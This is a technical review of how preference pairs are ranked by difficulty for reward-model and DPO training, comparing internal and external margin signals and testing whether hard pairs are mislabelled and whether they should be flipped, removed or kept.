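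A calibrated signal without such biases may still not identify wrong labels. Suppose 100 pairs have a reward distance of 2.2, at which people should prefer the higher-scoring response 90 percent of the time, and 90 of the labels agree with the scores while 10 contradict them. At least two situations fit these numbers. In the first, nine in ten people prefer the higher-scoring response in every pair, and the 10 contrary labels are all minority votes. In the second, people are unanimous about every pair, but the reward model is wrong about 10 of them. The 10 contrary labels are then all correct, and changing them to match the scores would add 10 mistakes.

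The calibration curve is the same in both cases. A second annotator could tell the cases apart by relabelling the 10 contested pairs. The new labels would match the reward model's preference on about nine pairs in the first case and on none in the second.

The second situation is a real concern with today's reward models. *DualEval* (2026) compares two of them with human votes, excluding ties. The publicly available one picked the human winner in 57 percent of 195 coding comparisons, 60 percent of 376 general ones and 71 percent of 120 mathematical ones. A proprietary one did better, at 74, 74 and 88 percent. Some of the votes must be mistaken, so these figures probably understate how often the reward models pick the better answer. Even so, the public model's result on code is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

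Suppose one label in six is wrong, and a reward model finds the better response 70 percent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators'. Among the labels that it contradicts, the share that are really wrong is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.7}{\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.7 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.3} \approx 0.32.$$

When the reward model contradicts a label, the chance that the label is wrong nearly doubles, but two out of three contradicted labels are still correct. With a reward model that is right 90 percent of the time, 64 percent of the contradicted labels would be wrong. A developer could then improve the labels overall by reversing all of them, but more than a third of the reversals would introduce errors.

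## Do the two signals agree with each other?

If internal and external signals rank pairs in nearly the same order, a developer can use whichever takes less computation. If they disagree, a result about pairs that are difficult by one signal may not hold for those that are difficult by the other.

### Joint distributions on UltraFeedback

Deng and colleagues plotted the two kinds of margin against each other for UltraFeedback. The external margin came from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For the implicit margin, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, about 3 percent of the dataset, and compared it with the same model before DPO. Nearly all the pairs were therefore new to the DPO-trained model.

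The paper calls the correlation between the two margins "notably weak". Pairs with large positive implicit margins had a broad range of external margins, including strongly negative ones, and pairs with large positive external margins had a similarly broad range of implicit margins. An appendix reports minimal correlation on four datasets. By contrast, implicit margins from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other.

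Deng and colleagues describe these correlations in words, without coefficients, so it is hard to tell how often the signals would select different pairs. If two margins are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of $\rho$, a pair in the top half of one ranking is also in the top half of the other with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If the two signals are jointly normal, the share of pairs in the easier half by one signal that are also in the easier half by the other is 53 percent for a correlation of 0.1, 60 percent for 0.3 and 86 percent for 0.9. If "notably weak" means about 0.1, keeping the easier half by one signal is almost the same as keeping a random half by the other.

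We should expect some disagreement even from perfect measurements, because the two signals measure different properties. The table below shows this for the four invented pairs from earlier. The external margin is what a perfect reward model would give under Bradley-Terry, calculated from the share of people who prefer the chosen response.

| Pair | Perfect external margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---:|---:|
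| Two pancake recipes | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| A multiplication | +4.6 | +0.1 |
| The capital of Australia | −3.2 | +3.0 |
| A letter in French | +3.9 | +0.5 |

Apart from the tie at +3.0, the two columns rank the pairs in opposite orders. Four invented pairs can't show how common such conflicts are, but the Australian pair has a large positive implicit margin and a strongly negative external one, a combination that Deng and colleagues found in real data.

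Measurement error weakens the correlation further. If the errors in the two signals are unrelated, the correlation between the signals is the product of their correlations with the true reward gap. For example, if the external margin correlated with the true gap at 0.5 and the implicit margin at 0.4, the two margins would correlate with each other at only 0.2.

The strong correlation between the margins of the two Llama sizes is good evidence that a small model trained on 2,000 pairs does not produce mostly random margins, since random errors in one model would not recur in the other. But the two models may share systematic errors, because they belong to the same family and Deng and colleagues' procedure trains its small models on the same sample of the data. Their agreement therefore shows that the implicit margin is repeatable but does not show that it is correct.

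### Length can create agreement or hide it

Length is one possible source of shared errors. If both Llama models drifted slightly in the same direction, their margins would rise and fall together with the difference in length. A partial correlation removes this effect. With $r_{ab}$ for the correlation between two margins, and $r_{aL}$ and $r_{bL}$ for their correlations with the length difference, it is

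$$r_{ab \cdot L} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{aL}\,r_{bL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{aL}^2)(1-r_{bL}^2)}}.$$

If the two implicit margins correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with length at 0.7, their partial correlation controlling for length is 0.61. The raw correlation therefore overstates how much the models agree on things other than length.

Length can also hide agreement. Suppose an outside reward model tends to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.5, while the small policy has drifted towards shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.5. If the two margins correlate at only 0.1, their partial correlation controlling for length is 0.47, which is fairly good agreement. The joint distributions don't separate length from other influences, so length could explain part of the strong correlation, part of the weak one, or both.

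### Two outside reward models

Outside reward models also disagree with each other. Deng and colleagues studied pairs from online training, where the policy writes several responses to each prompt and the two with the largest margin under a reward model form the pair. Many of these pairs were ambiguous under another reward model. They conclude that online data contains many redundant pairs, which may even be harmful.

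Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses inflates the gap between them, which would produce some of this ambiguity by itself. With five responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average gap of 2.3 would shrink to about 1.4 under a second reward model on the same scale whose scores correlate with the first model's at 0.6. If the five responses were equally good and the two models' errors were unrelated, the average signed gap under the second model would be 0. The plot is therefore good evidence that a maximum margin overstates how clear a pair is, but it doesn't show how closely two reward models would agree on randomly chosen pairs.

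### Curriculum stages rescored by an outside model

The stage plots in *Curriculum-RLAIF* seem to show much better agreement between an internal and an external signal. Lin and colleagues made the data for them by prompting a language model in different ways:

- In a quarter of the pairs, they prompted for one good response and one bad one.
- In half of the pairs, they combined an ordinary response with a deliberately good or deliberately bad one.
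- In the last quarter, both responses were ordinary.

Their own curriculum takes these groups in order, without scoring any pairs. The internal curriculum sorts the same data by the reward distances of the model in training. Lin and colleagues then scored every stage of both curricula with TextEval, the outside reward model. In both, the TextEval reward distances went from large in the first stage to small in the last, and the stages of the internal curriculum had narrower distributions.

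So the model in training and TextEval agree, at least roughly, about which of these pairs are easy. But the comparison doesn't include external sorting, so it doesn't support Lin and colleagues' inference from the narrower stages that the internal model judges difficulty more accurately. If they had sorted the pairs by TextEval's distances and then measured the stages with TextEval, the stages would not have overlapped at all. No internal model could therefore beat TextEval if accuracy were judged by how narrow the stages are.

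A fair comparison of the two signals needs a third measure of difficulty. On OpenAI's summarization data, for example, researchers could sort the same pairs by internal distance and then by external distance, and check which order better matches the annotators' confidence scores. Narrow stages may not be an advantage in training either, since Lin and colleagues suggest that a moderate range of difficulty within each stage may help a reward model generalize.

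The way the data was built also makes it easy for the two signals to agree. In a check, GPT-4o chose the deliberately good response over an ordinary one in 73 to 96 percent of comparisons, depending on the task and on the model that wrote the responses. The contrast should be greater when a deliberately good response is paired with a deliberately bad one, so most scorers should be able to separate these pairs from pairs of ordinary responses.

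Two scorers can then correlate well overall even if they agree only on which group a pair belongs to. Suppose half of the pairs have an average distance of 4 under both scorers and the other half an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. If the scorers' distances are unrelated within each half, their overall correlation is still 0.69. UltraFeedback was not built from groups like these, which may be one reason Deng and colleagues found so little correlation.

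The two papers also compare different quantities. Deng and colleagues compare a reward model's signed margin with an implicit margin, while Lin and colleagues compare the reward distances of two explicit reward models. If two scorers favor opposite responses, their signed margins have opposite signs, but their distances can still be similar.

### A 3-billion-parameter model's order for a 7-billion-parameter model

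In the transfer test by Gao and colleagues, the order from 3-billion-parameter models helped a 7-billion-parameter model slightly less than the order from copies of that model. They conclude that smaller models can provide some guidance, but that data selection works better when tailored to the target model.

This tests usefulness, so it measures agreement only indirectly. A model can learn equally well from two orders that differ in many places, for instance if they differ mainly in how they arrange the easy pairs. The slight advantage of the model's own order could also be partly due to chance.

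Deng and colleagues provide further evidence that rankings transfer between model sizes. They used the implicit margins of their 3-billion-parameter model to choose 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 19.33 percent, compared with 12.33 percent when it was trained on 6,000 random pairs. They didn't try choosing pairs by the larger model's own margins, so the result doesn't show how much using the smaller model's ranking lowers the win rate.

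In both experiments, the smaller model was trained on preference pairs from the same dataset as the larger one, whereas a ready-made outside reward model usually hasn't been trained on that dataset.

### Differences in training data and reference model

The signals probably diverge in large part because the small DPO model learns its preferences from the dataset's labels, while an outside reward model has learned its preferences from other data. Where those preferences conflict, the implicit margin will tend to favor the response labeled as preferred, and the external margin will tend to favor the other one.

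Deng and colleagues trained models on each signal's top 2,000 pairs, and their results only partly fit this explanation. On Anthropic's HH data, selection by implicit margin gave a win rate of 92.25 percent, ten points higher than selection by external margin. On the summarization data, the external margin gave 66.25 percent and the implicit margin 30.75 percent, which was also worse than random selection. The preferences a model learns from a small sample of a dataset are therefore not always a good guide to the rest of it. Since each signal did better on one dataset, it is also unlikely that one is simply a noisier version of the other.

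The small sample can also make the two signals disagree on topics it barely covers. If 2,000 pairs include almost nothing about tax law, a DPO model trained on them may have an implicit margin near 0 for two answers to a tax question, even when one is clearly better. A reward model trained on many such questions could give the same pair a large margin.

The choice of reference model affects only the implicit margin. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a log-probability 6 nats higher than the rejected one. If the reference model already favored the chosen response by 5 nats, the log-ratio gap is 1. If it favored the rejected response by 2 nats, the gap is 8. An outside reward model's margin is the same in both cases, so it might agree with the implicit margin under one reference model but not the other.

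### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Implicit rewards may also generalize worse than explicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from the same base models on the same preference data. They used three training sets (UltraFeedback, HH and conversations from Chatbot Arena) and tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The averages over the three training sets can be calculated from their results:

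| Base model | Own dataset, implicit (%) | Own dataset, explicit (%) | Other datasets, implicit (%) | Other datasets, explicit (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On familiar data, the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate, and the explicit one was more accurate in 52 percent of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 percent of them, with an average lead of about 3 points.

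Lin, Seto and colleagues then varied the prompts and the responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had newer Llama models answer them. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests. This may be because learning to write preferred responses is harder than learning to tell them apart from rejected ones, an explanation they take from earlier work.

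The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate. When the smallest Gemma model trained on Chatbot Arena data, its implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, a dataset of chat responses ranked by GPT-4. With the same training data, the implicit reward averaged 60.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 56.3 for the explicit one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also says that DPO's simplicity comes with weaker generalization, but it cites earlier work for this and adds no new measurements.

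A gap of 3 points in accuracy is too small to explain a very weak correlation. The low accuracy of both implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data matters much more. If an implicit reward is right on 60 percent of unfamiliar pairs and an explicit one on 64 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they prefer the same response in 53 percent of pairs. Under the same assumption, two explicit reward models that are each right on 64 percent would agree on 54 percent. Real models share some mistakes, so they will agree more often than this.

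Deng and colleagues' small DPO model also scored pairs from the dataset it had trained on, and Lin, Seto and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two kinds of reward in that setting. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the Skywork reward model had to generalize, not the DPO model. The weakness of implicit rewards is more of a concern for methods such as Qi and colleagues', which use a ready-made DPO model to rank data from elsewhere.

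## Is a difficult pair a mislabelled pair?

Developers who look for wrong labels often start with the pairs that a trained model finds hardest. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Most labels in a dataset are right, so a model trained on them learns the preferences that the data are meant to record.
2. A pair is difficult because its label conflicts with those preferences.
3. A label that conflicts with them is wrong.
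4. Reversing the labels of difficult pairs, or removing the pairs, will therefore improve training.

Step 1 works for scattered mistakes but not for mistakes that follow a pattern, such as the friendly paragraph about Sydney, which the model learned early. Step 2 depends on how far down the ranking a developer goes. A pair with a margin of +0.1 has a loss of 0.64 and may well be in the harder half of a dataset, even though the model agrees with its label. Step 3 doesn't account for annotators who want different things or models too weak to judge. Researchers can test step 4 directly by changing the labels and retraining, and the two best-known attempts reached opposite conclusions.

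### Ten reward models against the HH labels

Support for the argument comes mostly from Wang and colleagues. In 2024 they averaged the margins of ten reward models on each HH training pair and found that the average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. They then checked whether the labels on those pairs were wrong.

As one check, GPT-4 relabelled the pairs in a validation set that the ten models had not trained on. It agreed with the original label for 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4 percent of pairs with margins near 0, and 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest margins.

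If GPT-4's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', at least 84 percent of the labels in the lowest group are wrong. The share is 84 percent if GPT-4 always picks the better response and 92 percent if it does so 90 percent of the time. These 500 pairs are only about 3 percent of the validation set, so the result covers the extreme end of the ranking and is much weaker evidence about the whole quarter of pairs with negative margins.

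Human and machine labels also often disagree on ordinary data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) relabelled about 155,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena with a language model, and the new labels differed from the human ones 32 percent of the time. If every disagreement counted as a labelling error, nearly a third of the human votes would be wrong. The 84 percent disagreement in Wang's lowest group is far above this level, while the 46 percent near a margin of 0 is to be expected for close pairs.

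Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were right about half of the time, and those trained on the other six did clearly better. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

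Choosing the subsets by margin would produce much of this result even without labelling mistakes. Suppose four in five labels on borderline requests favour a refusal, one in five favours an answer, and every annotator has labelled honestly. The ten models learn to score refusals higher, so the minority's pairs get negative margins. A new model trained only on those pairs learns to prefer answers and agrees with 20 percent of the validation labels on such requests. Flipping the minority's labels before training raises that to 80 percent. The experiment therefore shows that the low-margin labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, which is step 2 of the argument. Evidence for step 3 has to come from GPT-4, which did not learn its preferences from these labels, though it may share some biases with the reward models.

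The results of their full training runs also depended on which validation labels they used. On the original labels, the reward models trained without correction did better than those trained on flipped or softened labels. On the labels from GPT-4, and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed, the corrected models were more stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but someone who trusted the annotators more than GPT-4 would conclude that the correction had made the models worse.

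Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary a lot. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH at 39 percent, well above the quarter of pairs with negative margins. Its estimate for SHP, 48 percent, probably includes many labels that are merely debatable. If 48 percent of the labels were wrong, there would be almost nothing to learn from SHP, but *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* found that a reward model trained on SHP was more accurate on UltraFeedback than one trained on HH.

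### Flipping the hardest 40 percent

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs are not necessarily data errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Argilla's 7,000-pair mix, starting with the pairs that had the lowest validation loss. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by ArmoRM, began to fall once training reached the harder pairs. To test whether wrong labels caused the fall, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, which would correct any that were wrong, and trained again. The win rate still fell, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

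They tested two other explanations on the same model and data. One was that a model forgets what it learned from easy pairs when it moves on to very different hard ones. To test this, they added randomly chosen pairs to every batch of the sorted data, so that training included easy pairs throughout. The results did not improve, which makes forgetting an unlikely cause. The shift in the data could still have other effects, because some of the hardest pairs have gushing chosen responses, and a model can pick up that style even when the same batch contains easy pairs.

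Raising or lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, neither prevented nor delayed the fall, so a wrong learning rate for the hard pairs does not seem to be the cause either. If the cause had been too much training overall, smaller updates should have delayed the fall. It happened at the same point in the data, which suggests that it depends on which pairs the model has reached. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity.

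In another experiment, Gao and colleagues flipped the UltraFeedback labels that an outside reward model, ArmoRM, identified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1 to 15.4 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. Treating every label as only 60 percent reliable gave 15.2 and 17.7 percent. Gao and colleagues take the small gains from flipping as further support for their view that difficult pairs are not necessarily data errors.

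### What flipping does to a mixed group

Flipping every label in a group reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half were wrong to begin with, because it also makes every correct label wrong. If 30 percent of the labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 70 percent wrong. A developer who sees no improvement after flipping can't tell from that result whether 3 percent or 30 percent of the labels were originally wrong.

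DPO's weighting makes this worse. Imagine 100 difficult pairs, of which 30 are mislabelled. The model has already trained on easier data, and it ranks the 30 against their labels with a margin of −3 and the other 70 in line with their labels with a margin of +1. The weights from the DPO gradient are then 0.95 for each mislabelled pair and 0.27 for each of the others. If all pairs are otherwise equally influential, the next update pushes the model as follows:

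| Treatment | Wrong labels afterwards | Total weight towards the better responses | Total weight towards the worse responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep all 100 pairs | 30 | 19 | 29 |
| Flip all 100 labels | 70 | 1 | 51 |
| Remove all 100 pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip only the 30 wrong labels | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The wrong labels do harm here because they outweigh the right ones, despite being in the minority. Yet flipping the whole group makes matters much worse, because it trains the model strongly against 70 correct rankings. Correcting only the wrong labels would solve the problem, and removing all the pairs would at least stop the damage. The experiment by Gao and colleagues can therefore count against the claim that most of the hardest 40 percent are mislabelled, but not against the claim that a large minority are.

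Their own inspection of the data suggests that some high-loss pairs are mislabelled and others are not. They flipped labels starting at the 60th percentile of validation loss, and all three pairs they examined near that point had been labelled correctly. One was a sum of two long numbers, and flipping taught the model to prefer the wrong answer. The others were a request for a translation from Japanese into Filipino and a question about whether cheerleaders at a sporting event could be lying down in a locker room. At the very top of the ranking, they judged two of the three pairs to be mislabelled. In one of these, the user asks for punctuation to be added to a line about a ferry trip. The chosen response adds it and then continues with an essay about the Inside Passage, while the rejected response contains only the punctuated line.

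So the two flipping experiments don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest tenths of a noisy dataset, where the model ranked every pair opposite to its label. Gao and colleagues flipped a much larger share of a dataset that they describe as high-quality. Even on HH, where a quarter of the average margins are negative, three in eight of the hardest 40 percent would be pairs that the model ranks as labelled, so its scores would give no reason to flip them.

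The small gains from ArmoRM's corrections are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If a reward model disputes a share $d$ of the labels, and a share $w$ of the disputed labels are wrong, flipping them raises the share of correct labels by

$$d\,(2w - 1).$$

If a reward model disagrees with 2 percent of the labels and is always right, flipping those labels raises label accuracy by 2 percentage points. The gain is the same if it disagrees with 20 percent and is right 55 percent of the time. In that second case, at least 11 percent of the labels were wrong before the correction, and the correction makes another 9 percent wrong. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the win rate alone.

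Changing labels may also have little effect on performance. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH after swapping a random share of the labels. Swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and the DeBERTa model stayed above 61 percent accuracy with up to 30 percent swapped. Correcting a similar number of scattered mistakes would presumably bring a similarly small gain, so a gain of 0.3 or 0.9 points is compatible with many wrong labels. However, random swaps partly cancel out, and mistakes that follow a pattern could do more harm.

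The swaps had a clearer effect on the margins, which shrank steadily as more labels were wrong. In a noisy dataset, correctly labelled pairs also get smaller margins and look more difficult, which is another problem with using a fixed threshold to find mislabelled pairs.

### Outside committees and the model's own margins

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. One approach uses an external signal. A committee of six public reward models votes on each pair, and a label counts as unreliable if more than half of them score the rejected response higher, or all of them in a stricter version. Another approach, modelled on Wang's method, uses an internal signal. Eight models trained on the dataset itself score every pair, and the pairs with the smallest average margins count as unreliable. For a single DPO model, ranking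 pairs by margin is the same as ranking them by loss.

For each approach, Yeh and Li either removed the flagged pairs or flipped their labels, then trained Llama3-8B with DPO. The table shows the average score that a reward model outside the committee gave the trained models' responses. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
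| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Own models, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own models, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee flagged gave the best score on all four datasets. Using the models' own margins to choose which pairs to remove did less well, even though Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the pairs and reported the best of the four results. The committee also needed less computation. It took under 6 hours for HH on four H200 chips, compared with under 16 hours for training and running the eight models.

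The comparison favours the committee in two ways. First, the grader is also an outside reward model, so it may give high scores to the same responses as the committee. With GPT-4o as the judge, the committee had a large lead on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, but it led by 5 of 200 prompts on HH, and the models' own margins led by 6 on UltraFeedback. Second, the eight models had trained on the pairs they scored, so they had partly memorized any wrong labels. A held-out loss like Gao's would be a fairer test of the internal signal, but none of the 13 methods uses one.

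Removal beat flipping in 13 of this benchmark's 16 comparisons between the two, which cover committees, own margins and a GPT-4o judge. Flipping clearly beat leaving the data alone only on HH. There, with a unanimous committee, flipping also beat removal, as one would expect if most of the flagged labels were wrong. The order was the same when Yeh and Li used two other reward models as graders. So HH probably contains many wrong labels, and a unanimous committee can find some of them.

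The pattern is different in PKU-SafeRLHF, where *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates label noise at only 1.4 percent. Removing the majority-flagged pairs raised the average score by more than 2 points, while flipping their labels cut the score in half. This suggests that most of those labels were right and that the pairs lowered the score for some other reason.

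On that dataset, removing the pairs selected by the unanimity rule lowered the score to 3.27, while removing those selected by the majority rule raised it to 8.48. This is harder to explain, because a unanimous vote is also a majority vote, so the majority rule removes all the same pairs and some more. Unstable training could be responsible, but the published scores don't include a spread across repeated runs. Majority removal still seems reliably helpful, at least for Llama3-8B, whose average score it raised in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset (eight algorithms and four datasets).

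### Flagged pairs with correct labels

Better results after filtering don't show that the filter found wrong labels. Another method in the benchmark keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without using the responses or the labels. It scored higher than filtering by the models' own margins on three of the four datasets.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee's majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a mere greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so the model learns little whichever one is preferred. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping them added mistakes.

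Other flagged pairs contain two responses of similar quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked existing datasets with an independent reward model, which often disagreed with the GPT-4 ratings behind UltraFeedback and with the average human ratings in HelpSteer. But the reward model's margins on HelpSteer clustered around 0, so many of the disagreements there involve such pairs. The reward model disagreed less on code, where missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

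A pair can also be difficult because it lacks a shortcut, such as a difference in length between the responses. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) predicts preferences with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. On HH and UltraFeedback, the probe's mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose responses had similar lengths. The paper treats these as the most subjective pairs. The probe may also have relied on length and had little other information to use when the lengths were similar, in which case the labels could be correct. A manual check of the probe's most confident mistakes found no consistent pattern.

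Yeh and Li's benchmark shows that an outside committee was the better guide for filtering, but they acknowledge that without verified labels it can't measure how many wrong labels each method finds or how many right ones it flags by mistake. Relabelling a sample would be a fairly cheap way to find out which signal is better at detecting wrong labels. If several careful annotators relabelled 200 random pairs from each tenth of a difficulty ranking, a developer would know the share of wrong labels in each tenth to within about 7 percentage points. The developer could then flip labels only in the tenths where clearly more than half were wrong, and check the remaining pairs one by one.

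## Should training keep or drop the difficult pairs?

A developer who has a difficulty ranking but no verified labels must decide which part of the ranking to train on. Gao and colleagues discard the pairs with the highest validation loss and report large gains. Qi and colleagues train only on the pairs with the smallest implicit margins and also report gains. For a single model, a high loss means a small signed margin, so the two papers seem to recommend opposite ends of the same ranking.

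### The easier half of UltraFeedback

Gao and colleagues propose Selective DPO, which drops the half of UltraFeedback with the higher validation loss and trains on the rest, from easy to hard. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (a set of demanding user prompts) and MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
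|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, easier half | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, easier half | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 8.0 |

Selective DPO raises Mistral's length-controlled win rate by 12 points, which is a large gain. For comparison, SimPO, which changes the loss function and keeps all the data, reached 21.5 percent on the same test. Part of Selective DPO's gain in raw win rate comes from longer answers. Its raw win rate is higher than its length-controlled rate, while ordinary DPO's is lower, and this shift is what happens when answers get longer. The length-controlled rate is therefore the safer guide.

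The comparison with ordinary DPO is also a little uneven. The ordinary DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, whereas Gao and colleagues trained the Selective DPO models themselves and tried five learning rates. They also settled on 50 percent after looking at earlier runs on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, so the headline gain partly reflects a choice tuned to those prompts. The earlier runs did not use Arena-Hard, and the easier half still scored higher there, by 6.6 points for Mistral and 8.2 for Llama.

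The earlier runs are the fairer test in one respect, because Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three times each, and tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO before reusing it on the selected data. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 percent. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones.

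The judge in these runs was the reward model ArmoRM. If its scores reflect the most common preferences in the dataset, it will give lower scores to a model that learns the exceptions, whether or not those exceptions are right. But models trained on the easier half also did better on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, so bias in ArmoRM can't explain the whole effect.

Dropping hard pairs lowered mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral scored 40.7 percent before preference training, 30.4 percent after DPO on all the pairs and 14.5 percent after DPO on the easier half. The other three models also scored lower with the easier half than with all the pairs, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues note that mathematical pairs tend to have high losses, so the cut removes many of them. They add that Mistral often gave the right answer in a conversational style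 that the test's scoring rule rejects. Training on the easiest 60 percent instead of 50 raised Mistral's score to 28.6 percent. A single cut-off for the whole dataset therefore removes much more of some subjects than others, and a chat benchmark won't show the resulting loss.

### Does a larger model tolerate harder pairs?

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from difficult pairs to the model's limited capacity, so a larger model should benefit from training on more of them. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla's 7,000-pair mix, ordered from easy to hard, and scored them with ArmoRM during training. Over ten runs per size, the win rate peaked on average after 63.7 percent of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71.2 percent for the 7-billion and 81.3 percent for the 14-billion.

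These peaks are the tops of parabolas fitted to the scores, and a parabola can have a top within the data even if the scores never fall. Suppose the win rate follows the curve

$$w(x) = 1 - e^{-x/0.3},$$

where $x$ is the share of the data used so far. It rises all the way to the end, yet the best-fitting parabola peaks at 82 percent. The result for the largest model is therefore compatible with hard pairs that add little and do no harm. If the curve levels off sooner, with 0.2 in place of 0.3, the fitted peak moves to 73 percent. So the trend across sizes could partly reflect how quickly each model's win rate levels off.

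That doesn't refute the capacity explanation. The win rates of the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models did fall on hard pairs, and a stronger model could plausibly learn from a long addition that a weaker one can only memorize. But the evidence for a threshold that grows with capacity comes from three sizes of one model family, one small dataset and one judge.

### The tenth with the smallest margins

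Qi and colleagues score the pairs in each dataset with an aligned Llama 3 model and train only on the 10 percent with the lowest margins. They used SHP, UltraFeedback and two synthetic datasets, Skywork and RLHFlow. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o, for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that scored 2.57 percent before DPO.

| Dataset | Lowest-margin tenth (%) | Random tenth (%) | Full set (%) |
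|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

If raw win rates are counted as well, the lowest-margin tenth beat the full set in seven of eight comparisons. But most of the saving in data doesn't depend on difficulty, because a random tenth (middle column) delivered at least 92 percent of the full set's improvement and also beat the full set on Skywork.

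The selection itself adds 0.9 to 1.3 points over the random tenth. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 18 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of the four leads would mean much alone. All four favor the selection, though, which is some evidence that it helps.

Hard pairs were more useful for training reward models. Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same selections and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. Training on the lowest-margin tenth gave higher accuracy than training on the random tenth, by 1.7 points for SHP, 4.0 for Skywork, 3.1 for UltraFeedback and 1.3 for RLHFlow. Much of the gain came from a category of deliberately tricky chat pairs, where accuracy rose from 64.3 to 77.9 percent with the Skywork data. This makes sense because a reward model has to tell responses apart, and close or misleading pairs train it to do that.

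In the reward-model results that Qi and colleagues published, their method beats the full set in 11 of 20 cases. Including the DPO results brings this to 18 of 28, or 64 percent, which is below the "over 67.5 percent" they claim in the paper's summary. Reward models trained on the full set have higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets and higher reasoning accuracy on all four.

They also checked whether the method simply picks long responses. The selected Skywork pairs are about 7 percent longer than average. Training on the longest tenth gave 73.0 percent accuracy, compared with 75.9 percent for their method and 71.9 percent for random pairs, so length accounts for at most a modest part of the gain.

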